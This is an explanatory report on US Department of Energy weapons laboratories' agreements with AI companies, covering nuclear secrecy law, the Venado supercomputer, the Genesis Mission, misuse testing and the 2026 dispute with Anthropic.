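# AI companies in the US national laboratories and the nuclear weapons program

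## The weapons laboratories, nuclear secrecy and frontier models

Since 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI models have signed agreements with the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. Scientists in its laboratories now use commercial models, some of them on a classified supercomputer called Venado. Government specialists test whether the models would help someone build a weapon, and the companies have joined the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. People disagree about whether this is wise, often over different issues.

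### The department and its laboratories

The Department of Energy dates from 1977, but its weapons work goes back through the Atomic Energy Commission to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The department designs, produces and maintains nuclear warheads, while the Department of Defense develops and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry them. Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, has been responsible for the warheads. The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), put the agency's funding for weapons activities at $19.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 and the request for fiscal year 2026 at $24.9 billion.

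NNSA also works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, materials and know-how, and to counter nuclear terrorism. Its weapons scientists are possible users of AI companies' models, and its nonproliferation specialists know which answers from those models would be dangerous.

The department has 17 national laboratories. Most do mainly civilian research, though several of these, including Argonne and Oak Ridge, also contribute to NNSA's weapons work. Three laboratories design and certify the weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore designed the nuclear explosive in every US warhead. Sandia designs the parts that arm, fuze and fire it, and fits the warhead to the missile or aircraft.

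| Laboratory | Founded | Work on warheads | Permanent staff, October 2024 | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 1943 | Nuclear explosive; plutonium cores | 12,800 | Triad National Security (Battelle, Texas A&M, University of California) |
| Lawrence Livermore, California | 1952 | Nuclear explosive | 8,600 | Lawrence Livermore National Security (Bechtel, University of California and others) |
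| Sandia, New Mexico and California | 1949 | Non-nuclear parts; integration of the weapon | 14,200 | A subsidiary of Honeywell |

The government owns the weapons laboratories, but contractors run them. Private organizations manage and staff 16 of the 17 national laboratories this way, so a warhead physicist at Los Alamos works for Triad, not the federal government. NNSA itself has about 2,000 federal employees, a number that Congress limits. It supervises its contractors through field offices. According to NNSA's *Locations*, most of these offices are next to the sites they oversee and employ specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity, nuclear operations and contract administration. Private companies have worked inside the weapons complex for decades, but an AI company differs from Honeywell or Bechtel because it brings a finished product that it designed for the general public and continues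 to sell elsewhere.

The arrangement also affects who signs agreements with AI companies. Los Alamos announced its 2025 partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as the laboratory's own agreement. In December of that year, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy. Such a memorandum states an intention to cooperate and is not itself a purchase agreement.

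For most of their history the weapons laboratories checked their designs by exploding them. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, by its own count. The Soviet Union declared a halt to its testing in October 1991, and majorities of both parties in Congress responded the next year with a US moratorium, over the objections of President George H. W. Bush's administration (Arms Control Association, *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*). In 1993 President Clinton decided that the country did not need further tests and set up what became known as stockpile stewardship, in which scientists inspect aging warheads, simulate them on very large computers, and run "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The directors of the three laboratories report on the health of the stockpile every year to the President and Congress.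 The moratorium has held since, though its future is now less certain. In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries (quoted in Axios, *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs*, 2025). That December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what change of policy, if any, would follow (*U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025). The underground blast that NNSA set off in Nevada on September 30 used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of other countries' tests (NNSA, 2026).

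### Secrets that nobody has to declare secret

Most US government secrets are created when an official with classification authority judges that releasing the information would harm national security and marks it as classified. This system rests on an executive order, which a president can rewrite, and the secrecy normally expires on a set date or after a set event unless someone extends it.

An act of Congress governs nuclear information instead. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which a 1954 act of the same name replaced, created a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, the legal definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government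 has removed from the category. Unlike information under ordinary classification rules, a new fact about warhead design is therefore secret from the moment it exists until somebody reviews and releases it. A 1995 Department of Energy pamphlet lists examples of Restricted Data, including the dimensions of weapon parts, the amount of nuclear material in a weapon, the number of detonators and the technology of uranium enrichment.

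People in the field call such information "born classified". Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, traces the practice to the Manhattan Project, which classified all information about atomic energy from the start and did not seriously consider what to release until the war was ending.

The definition of Restricted Data makes no exception for people outside government, and the criminal provision, the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone who holds the information "lawfully or unlawfully". However, an older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Privately generated restricted data*, required the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to decide personally, and in writing, before the department could classify information that private persons had produced without a government contract. The department rewrote its regulations in 2018, and the Code's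 part on *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* changed again in mid-2026, so the old rule is not a reliable guide to the current procedure. The statute is broad enough that a chatbot's output could in principle fall under it if the output contained real weapon design information that the government has never released.

Despite its name, "Formerly Restricted Data" is still classified. It covers information such as the size of the stockpile and the locations of the weapons, which the Department of Energy controls jointly with the Department of Defense. According to the 1995 pamphlet, a document without a Restricted Data marking, particularly a historical one, may still contain Restricted Data. Anyone assembling laboratory documents to train an AI model therefore cannot rely on the markings to keep classified information out.

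A person needs an "access authorization" from the Department of Energy to see Restricted Data. According to an older set of the department's answers to applicants, this is nearly the same as another agency's security clearance, except that it allows access to Restricted Data. People need the higher of its two main levels, the Q clearance, to see the most sensitive weapons information, and even then they may see only what their official duties require. An engineer from an AI company whose work involved exposure to warhead data would need a Q clearance, just as a Livermore physicist does.

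### Models, weights and where they sit

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The ones discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write software and work through technical problems. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a large enough computer can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards.

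Nearly all customers use a frontier model without having its weights. Their questions travel over the internet to a data center where the company runs the model, and the answers travel back. The company can see or log this traffic if its contract allows, filter it for misuse, replace the model with a better one overnight, and cut off a customer's access. The customer has only its own questions to guard, but those questions leave its premises, so a scientist cannot include Restricted Data in a question to an ordinary commercial service.

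The alternative is to copy the weights onto a machine the government controls. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January 2025 that it would install OpenAI's o-series models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, on Venado, and that the machine would move to a classified network that researchers from all three weapons laboratories share. An air gap physically separates such a network from the internet and from every unclassified network. Questions and answers stay inside the network, but the company cannot monitor for misuse from its own offices or update the model remotely. The model does not improve until somebody carries in a newer one, and the frontier models of early 2025 are no longer at the frontier. The laboratory must also protect another copy of the valuable weights.

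Cloud systems can be classified, however. NNSA has authorized a cloud environment with Amazon Web Services to process secret and Restricted Data, the agency's first of this kind, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. A report that a laboratory uses a model "in the cloud" therefore does not establish which network the work runs on, who holds the weights or who can read users' questions.

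### Using, testing and training

Public argument about AI in the weapons laboratories tends to run together three activities that carry different risks.

Scientists at the laboratories mostly use models to summarize literature, draft code or suggest approaches, and then check the results. Los Alamos said in January 2025 that staff across the national laboratories were using OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, such as designing new materials and quantum algorithms. This use does not change a model's weights. The model can work with a secret that a scientist types in, but it does not retain the secret unless someone stores the exchange and uses it in later training. The main dangers are that someone believes a wrong answer or enters a question containing secrets on a network not approved for them.

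In misuse testing, or red-teaming, government experts ask a model what a would-be bomb maker might ask and judge how much its answers would help. The testers need to know nuclear secrets to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, but the model needs no access to them, and the company may learn little more than the overall result. Such tests can take place on an unclassified system, separate from any warhead program, and are meant to make the public product safer. The same approach is used in other fields. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes work with Los Alamos on evaluations of how scientists can safely use AI systems in biology laboratories.

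Training a model on laboratory data is different because it changes the weights. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a chosen collection of data, so that it learns material that is not on the public internet. This is appealing because the national laboratories hold experimental results that exist nowhere else. But models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and researchers have struggled to reliably remove specific information from a trained model. If a model were trained on Restricted Data, a copy of its weights could contain those secrets. Fine-tuning a commercial model on weapons data also goes much further than laboratory scientists' long-standing uses of machine learning, such as training their own small models to imitate slow physics simulations.

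OpenAI and the department's laboratories held a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", in which more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields. The scientists also graded the answers and gave OpenAI structured feedback for its future systems. This is quite different from training models on laboratory archives, but it did move expert knowledge from the laboratories toward a commercial product.

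### Who holds which view

Laboratory and agency leaders argue that they need AI and must adopt it quickly. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said when he announced the OpenAI partnership that threats to the country were growing more complex and that the laboratory needed new technology to meet them. Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, told a conference audience that his agency was the leading customer for high-performance computing for some 30 years because it needed to simulate thermonuclear explosions. Private investment in AI far exceeds the government's, and "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace", he said. He argued that an agency that takes five to seven years to buy a tool will receive one that industry has already abandoned. His argument concerns the risk of not adopting AI, and does not show that the models have yet improved the work.

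The companies talk mostly about science. OpenAI calls frontier AI a potential "new kind of scientific instrument" and says it needs researchers and real laboratories to learn where its models help and where they fall short. It names fusion energy as a field where the department would contribute facilities, modeling tools and data. The same account includes the weapons laboratories under the heading of scientific and technical research and does not use the word "warhead." The companies also have a commercial interest in a customer of this size and standing.

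Many arms control advocates defend stockpile stewardship because it lets the country maintain its nuclear weapons without explosive tests. The Arms Control Association argues that there is no technical, military or political reason to resume testing, and that doing so would undermine the stewardship program. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, has said that new tests would help Russia and China more than the United States, which has far more test data and much better computational tools. By this reasoning, better simulation is welcome. But tools for understanding old warheads may also help to design new ones, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts fear new designs would bring demands to test them.

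Critics can object on grounds of safety or secrecy whatever their view of nuclear weapons. Those who worry about safety point out that language models make confident mistakes, and that even their developers cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. They doubt that such a system belongs in work where an undetected error could be grave. Among those who worry about secrecy, some fear that secrets will leak through the model weights or company staff, while others fear that classification will hide the models' failures from outside scientists, the public and most of Congress. Many people with either of these fears about secrecy still want government experts to test commercial models for nuclear misuse.

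## The agreements between AI companies and the laboratories since 2024

The AI companies' agreements with the Department of Energy vary considerably in what they require. Under some, government specialists test a model, and under others, laboratory staff use one. The largest batch, signed by 24 organizations in December 2025, consists only of memoranda of understanding. The parties have mostly announced these agreements in press releases, usually describing them as partnerships or collaborations and rarely giving a price.

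### Tests, licenses and a supercomputer, 2024 and 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first worked with NNSA on testing. Accounts differ on whether this work began in February or April 2024. Anthropic gives April, and says it was the first frontier developer to have NNSA and the national laboratories evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. The aim was to find out how language models might add to nuclear dangers or help reduce them. In an arrangement like this, weapons specialists test a model but do not use it in their work. In August 2025 the agency and the company also built a tool to detect when people use AI to seek nuclear weapons knowledge for harmful ends. Salem (2026) mentions the project in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

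OpenAI's relationship with Los Alamos also grew out of testing, in this case of whether models could help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published on January 30, announced a much broader agreement with the national laboratories, which have about 15,000 scientists according to the company. The concrete commitment covers only the three weapons laboratories, which would share o1 or another o-series model that OpenAI and Microsoft would install on Venado. The announcement does not give a price or duration, or indicate whether the government would pay.

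Most of the uses that OpenAI listed are civilian, including disease, the power grid and high-energy physics. A separate paragraph covers nuclear weapons and describes the laboratories' task as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. For this work OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. The company did not explain who would do the review, or whether it could turn down a use that a laboratory wanted. A year later, Anthropic was cut off from much of its federal business for several weeks in a dispute over how much say a supplier should have in how its model is used.

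Anthropic also took part in the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session, a one-time event in February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week. It expected scientists to try the model on literature searches, hypotheses, experiment plans, code and the analysis of results, and it planned to use their feedback to improve Claude.

In July 2025 Claude became available across Lawrence Livermore. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* puts the laboratory's workforce at nearly 10,000, and adds that Lawrence Berkeley, a civilian laboratory of the same department, also had Claude. Like OpenAI's 15,000, this is the number of people who might use the product, not the number who did, and it apparently includes more than the permanent staff. Legally, the arrangement was a license for employees to use a commercial service, much closer to an office software subscription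 than to the installation on Venado.

A month later Anthropic reached a similar but much wider agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other federal agencies. The agreement made Claude available to all three branches of government. According to Axios, several AI companies offered federal agencies low prices that year, hoping that use would spread.

The OpenAI model was running on Venado by August 28, seven months after the January announcement (NNSA 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. Venado dates from 2024 and was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each of which joins an ordinary processor to a graphics processor suited to AI. Scientists used Venado in its first year for work on materials, DNA and the power grid, but the plan had always been to move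 the machine to a classified network.

The move changed Venado's uses, and NNSA now put the study of plutonium aging first, followed by guardrails against biological threats. Plutonium aging is central to stockpile stewardship because scientists have to judge how the decades-old cores of US warheads change as they decay. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, said the agency was also applying its computers and AI to diagnostic data, experiment design and facility operations. Thom Mason of Los Alamos called the work on Venado the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind. The laboratory planned another AI machine, for basic science, in 2026.

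### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission, on November 24, 2025. It put the Department of Energy in charge of a platform that would bring together the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and it set deadlines:

- 60 days (January 23, 2026): name at least 20 scientific and technological challenges for the program.
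- 90 days (February 22): identify the computing that the program could use, including industry's.
- 120 days (March 24): choose a first set of data and models, and plan how to add more securely.
- 240 days (July 22): review the laboratories' robotic facilities, which AI systems might direct.
- 270 days (August 21): try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.

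It is hard to tell from outside which of these deadlines the department met. The list of challenges exists, since the department built its first call for research proposals around it. The platform also exists in some form. On July 22 the department promised the winners of that call access to it, including software for AI agents, models from industry partners and supercomputer time, and FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* lists the platform's unveiling among the first year's achievements. The department therefore probably met the August target at least in part, but neither source gives a date for a demonstration. The tasks due at 90, 120 and 240 days are internal inventories and reviews, and the department's February and July announcements do not mention them. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told FedScoop in November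 2026 that getting existing datasets ready for AI still required a "huge amount of effort", though teams had by then prepared hundreds of them.

The memoranda of understanding came less than a month after the order. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), from December 18, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the developers of large models. It also lists chip and computer makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Dell, cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and the data-analysis company Palantir. The signatories had either expressed interest in response to a public request for information or already had a related project with the department or its laboratories. The department was still collecting answers to two such requests when it made the announcement. One sought partners for AI models. The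 other, open until January 23, 2026, was titled "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security", so the department evidently wanted the companies for more than open science.

The Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium on February 9, 2026. According to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), the consortium matches members with partners, publicizes funding, signs agreements and tracks projects. Its working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing and robotics. TechWerx, an intermediary operated by the research institute RTI International, runs the consortium for the department. By July the members included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. Gil put the number of participating organizations at around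 70 in November.

At the first Genesis Mission Summit on July 22, 2026, officials announced that members had also pledged more than $800 million in support. The Department of Energy (2026) describes the pledges as computing resources and credits, access to models, cloud infrastructure, scientific expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. Only the direct funding is clearly cash, and the department did not say how much of the total it made up. By November the figure had grown to $2.5 billion, which FedScoop describes as computing, model access, "tokens and more". Tokens are the units of text by which companies meter and sell the use of their models. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* likewise describes the sum as computing resources and technology contributions.

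Most of the $2.5 billion is therefore probably in kind. A company that donates access to its own model presumably values the gift at a price it set itself, and supplying the service may cost it much less. The company also gains users, feedback and a place on government systems. The credits can still be useful to the scientists who receive them, but a laboratory can't spend them on staff or instruments.

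Public money pays for the research itself. The Department of Energy issued a $293 million call for proposals and, on July 22, chose the first 278 projects. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 168 projects led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits. Though companies lead few projects, 157 of them take part in some role, compared with 142 universities. The largest project, at $60 million over three years, is meant to use AI to build nuclear power facilities faster and run them more cheaply. The department said that selection opened negotiations but did not commit it to any funding.

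The Department of Energy chose 18 more projects on October 8. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297, one more than the two announcements add up to. Gil said the department had received more than 5,000 proposals, so fewer than 6 percent succeeded. According to MeriTalk, the teams usually own their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them.

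The mission's federal funding is less settled than its partnerships. "We are limited by funding," Gil said. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop, which does not break down the sum. By late November, Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal year 2027, and both chambers had refused the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. A stopgap law due to expire on December 11 kept the department and its laboratories at the previous year's funding levels.

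### What each agreement amounts to

The table sorts the agreements by legal type. The parties have published few of the contracts, so classifying an agreement as a license or a purchase is partly a matter of judgment.

| Type | Date | Parties | What it provides | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | April 2024 (February in some accounts) | Anthropic, NNSA | Evaluation of a model for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment | One model at first |
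| Testing | February 2025 | Department laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic | 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session | More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories |
| Testing and development | August 2025 | Anthropic, NNSA | Tool for detecting nuclear misuse | Not public |
| License | January 2025 | OpenAI, Los Alamos, with Microsoft | An o-series model on Venado, running by August 2025 | Three weapons laboratories |
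| License | July 2025 | Anthropic, Lawrence Livermore | Claude for laboratory staff | Nearly 10,000 employees |
| Purchase | August 2025 | Anthropic, General Services Administration | Terms on which federal agencies could obtain Claude | All three branches of government |
| Memorandum | December 2025 | Department of Energy, 24 organizations | Statement of interest in the Genesis Mission | No purchase |
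| Membership | February 2026 | Department of Energy, consortium members | Working groups, shared resources, pledges | $2.5 billion pledged by November 2026, mostly in kind |
| Research awards | July and October 2026 | Department of Energy, research teams | Funding, and access to partners' models | 297 projects |

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, as Salem notes. The announcements of the laboratory agreements include no comparable figure, so it is difficult to say whether the companies are serving the weapons laboratories as a business, as a subsidized way into government, or as a public service. The answer may well differ between agreements.

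The nearest foreign parallel is a framework agreement that the French armed forces ministry concluded with Mistral AI, a French model developer, at the end of 2025. It also covers public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), whose military division designs French warheads. The CEA can obtain Mistral's models under the agreement, but this does not show that its weapon designers use them. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but neither was with the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads.

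### The break with Anthropic

In a social media post on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Department of Defense, six months to phase it out. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic had refused to give up its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk and barring military contractors from doing any business with it.

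The Department of Energy was not a party to that dispute, but it acted on the next working day. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which later decided the case, describes what the agencies did. On Monday, March 2, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's models, and sent the company stop-work orders. Such orders are normally issued under existing contracts, so NNSA was presumably paying Anthropic for work that the ruling does not describe. Over the weekend, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, had already turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. The General Services Administration ended its agreement with Anthropic and removed Claude from its catalog.

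By March 6 the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem. The spokesperson did not say whether the testing for nuclear misuse would continue. The presidential order applied to all of Anthropic's technology, so read literally it covered both the laboratories' own use of Claude, such as Livermore chemists using it to write code, and the testing meant to keep a public chatbot from helping people build nuclear weapons.

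Hegseth's separate ban on commerce between Anthropic and military contractors gave the laboratories another reason for confusion, because some of the companies that run them, including Honeywell and Bechtel, also work for the military. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz 2026) found that defense contractors and federally funded laboratories were unsure whether using Claude for routine tasks such as summarizing papers or debugging code would put their government work at risk. Some were freezing new uses of Claude, separating accounts and data by contract, or looking at other companies' models.

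Anthropic sued on March 9, and Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary block on March 26 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). After a seven-day delay, the order barred the agencies from carrying out the president's directive and restored the situation as of February 27. It did not require anyone to use Claude, and agencies could still change suppliers under ordinary law, as long as they were not doing so to comply with the directive.

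On August 27, 2026, the day the six-month phase-out would have ended, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by not giving it a chance to respond beforehand. National security, she wrote, was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". As evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur, she cited their talks with the company since April about using its new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity and other sensitive work.

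Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies may impose sanctions or issue orders only as the law allows. Lin found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had broken this rule, including the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories. The government argued that agencies had merely done some "internal IT housekeeping" in choosing between optional models. Lin disagreed, since agency after agency had said that it was cutting ties because of the president's directive. She did not find a violation by five other agencies, because the record did not show that their steps were final. Energy's inclusion among the eight is a little surprising, given that the NNSA measures she describes were a pause and stop-work orders. The department may still end its contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons.

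Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the company had challenged that decision in a different court. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that restrictions built into Claude could keep it from performing as the military expected. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that is open about its safety limits.

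Lin's injunction remains in force alongside the appeals court's decision because the two cases concern different laws, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported on November 13 that Anthropic had challenged the September ruling. The surviving designation governs the Pentagon's systems and contracts, so it does not on its face prevent a laboratory from using Claude for Energy Department work. But the weapons laboratories also do projects for the Pentagon and would presumably have to keep Claude out of those. A laboratory might find it simpler to keep one set of tools, without Claude, for everyone.

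### What the laboratories use now

OpenAI's position is the clearest. Staff across the national laboratories were still using its models regularly in August 2025, according to NNSA, and the February order did not target OpenAI. Los Alamos last publicly identified a model on Venado more than a year ago, when it named o3, and may well have installed a newer one since. Research teams with Genesis awards can also use models from the mission's industry partners, though the July announcement did not specify which companies' models.

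It is harder to establish whether Livermore still uses Claude. Axios listed it as available there at the end of February 2026, just as the president's order came out. About five weeks later, the injunction removed the legal obligation to stop using it, but by then the laboratory could have moved to another product, and the ruling did not require it to move back. Lin's account of that March mentions NNSA but not the individual laboratories, so it does not settle whether Livermore ever stopped using Claude.

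## The case for bringing commercial models into the laboratories

President Trump's order against Anthropic made the future of its products at the laboratories uncertain, but the Department of Energy continued to rely on commercial models. Brandon Williams of NNSA, Darío Gil of the Genesis Mission and Energy Secretary Chris Wright have all defended that policy. Thom Mason of Los Alamos and the companies broadly agree.

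Supporters argue that companies spend far more on AI than the government does, and that their products change within months, so a government agency that takes five to seven years to buy a system gets one that is already obsolete. They say the laboratories need the best tools available because they have urgent work and too few engineers, and because rival states will use such tools too. If the government built a separate AI system, they argue, that system would fall behind, and so would the laboratories.

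In the June speech that FedScoop reported, Williams compared AI to a river, with industry in the middle, where the current is fastest, and agencies that build their own closed systems drifting toward the backwaters. He recommends the commercial cloud because its suppliers keep it up to date. Jamison (2026) reports in *NNSA’s Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission* that the agency is replacing isolated development environments with cloud platforms, and that its new classified cloud will run its first Genesis Mission work.

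Wright puts more weight on the division of labor. He says that the government will not design or build the biggest new machines, and that it should make quick business deals that suit both sides (GovCIO Media & Research, *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*, 2026). Gil talks more about civilian science. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026), and Gil has called its consortium of companies and laboratories a "powerful engine for innovation" (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium*, 2026).

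### How well the premises hold up

The claim about money is the easiest to accept. Eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis consortium on October 8, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia's pledge alone is close to the $1.2 billion that the White House requested for the department's AI and quantum office, though it probably costs Nvidia less than its stated value.

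However, the government could pay for a serious AI program if it wanted one. NNSA's request for weapons activities in fiscal year 2026 was about ten times what the 11 companies pledged, and the Pentagon expects to commit more than $1.3 billion to the Genesis Mission in fiscal year 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The government could not match the whole industry's spending, but a laboratory may not need that much.

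The premise that purchasing is slow is also generally true, though the government has already found ways around it. OpenAI's model was running on Venado within months of the agreement. Oak Ridge planned to have a new AMD supercomputer, Lux, running by July 2026. It leases the machine and supplies the data, space, power and cooling. Such arrangements avoid the five-to-seven-year cycle, but a laboratory could also lease a machine to run a model it had downloaded for free. Slow purchasing is therefore a reason to change how the government buys, whichever models it uses.

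Williams's best evidence that the laboratories need these tools is Aires Tide, an 11-foot test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, describes how engineers designed it with a commercial model. They gave the model the specifications, and it produced thousands of initial designs. Simulations on El Capitan, a Livermore supercomputer, narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then refined the design together, and people made the final choice. The agency 3D-printed the result in a nickel alloy. Williams says that a conventional test vehicle costs $1 million to $2 million and that making one in-house may cut the cost of a flight test by a factor of ten.

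Aires Tide is a good example of how a commercial model can be used, but it doesn't show that the laboratories need the *best* model. Williams does not compare the commercial model with a weaker one, or with the design software that engineers already had. The saving may also be due as much to the printer as to the AI. NNSA's chief information officer, James Wolff, makes a more modest case in FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce*. He says AI makes the work better and faster, so the agency can probably manage with fewer people. An office can save time on coding and paperwork with a model that is a little behind the best.

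The premise about rival states has the least public evidence behind it. Williams says the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, not an arms race. He argues that rivals have less reason to introduce new nuclear weapons if the United States can field tailored ones quickly. He gives no evidence about how Russian or Chinese weapons laboratories use AI, and most such evidence would be secret. It is reasonable to assume they use it, since Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download. It is less clear that a short American lag would matter. Siegfried Hecker's point about test data applies here, since no rival can close the American lead in that data by getting a language model a year earlier.

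### Laboratory-built, open and commercial models

A laboratory has at least four options and can combine them, although Williams treats a separate government system as the alternative to the commercial cloud.

| Option | Capability | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model the laboratory trains itself | Strong on narrow scientific tasks, far from the frontier on general ones | High: computers, specialist staff and data | Nearly complete |
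| An openly downloadable model on a government machine | Usually some months behind the best commercial models | Computers and staff, often with no license fee | High: no supplier can take back the copy |
| A commercial model on a government machine, as on Venado | Close to the frontier at first, then aging | License terms not public | Partial: the copy stays, but new versions depend on the company |
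| A commercial model in the cloud | The newest available | Subscription or charge per use, with steep early discounts | Low |

The department still plans to build its own models. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) lists classified AI development and advanced model capabilities among NNSA's tasks in the program. In December 2025 the department planned to invest more than $320 million in the mission's AI capabilities, though this covers more than training models. Laboratory scientists have the advantage when the task is narrow and the data are their own, as with a surrogate model, which imitates a slow physics simulation. A company has little reason to build such a model, and a general chatbot can't replace one. The argument for commercial products is weak for such tasks, and Williams doesn't really make it.

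His argument is much stronger for general work such as writing code and searching the literature. A laboratory that wanted its own general-purpose model would have to hire people whom companies pay very well, and then train a replacement model every year or so. No national laboratory has publicly shown a general-purpose model that rivals the leading commercial ones.

Openly downloadable models are the more serious alternative, and Williams does not discuss them in his speech or essay. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published the weights of capable models. OpenAI released two, under the name gpt-oss, in August 2025. A laboratory can copy such a model onto an air-gapped machine, study its weights and train it further without asking the developer. But it then has to maintain the model itself. A weapons laboratory would also have good reason to be wary of a Chinese model.

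The usual objection to open models, that they trail the best commercial ones, matters less behind an air gap than elsewhere. According to Williams's essay, an industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos loading its model onto Venado and making sure it worked securely. OpenAI released o3, the last model publicly known to be on the machine, in April 2025. A laboratory that installed a new open model every few months could end up with a better tool than one that installed a commercial model every two years. To find out how much the lag matters, the department would need to test both kinds on the laboratories' own problems, and it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

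Taken literally, Williams's river argument also counts against Venado, which is a closed government system with a commercial model inside. Only the cloud keeps pace in the way he describes. But a cloud customer can also lose the newest model without warning. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and the company said it would switch them off for all its customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The restrictions lasted weeks, until about the beginning of July (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). A copy on a laboratory's own machine would have kept running unless the government itself had turned it off.

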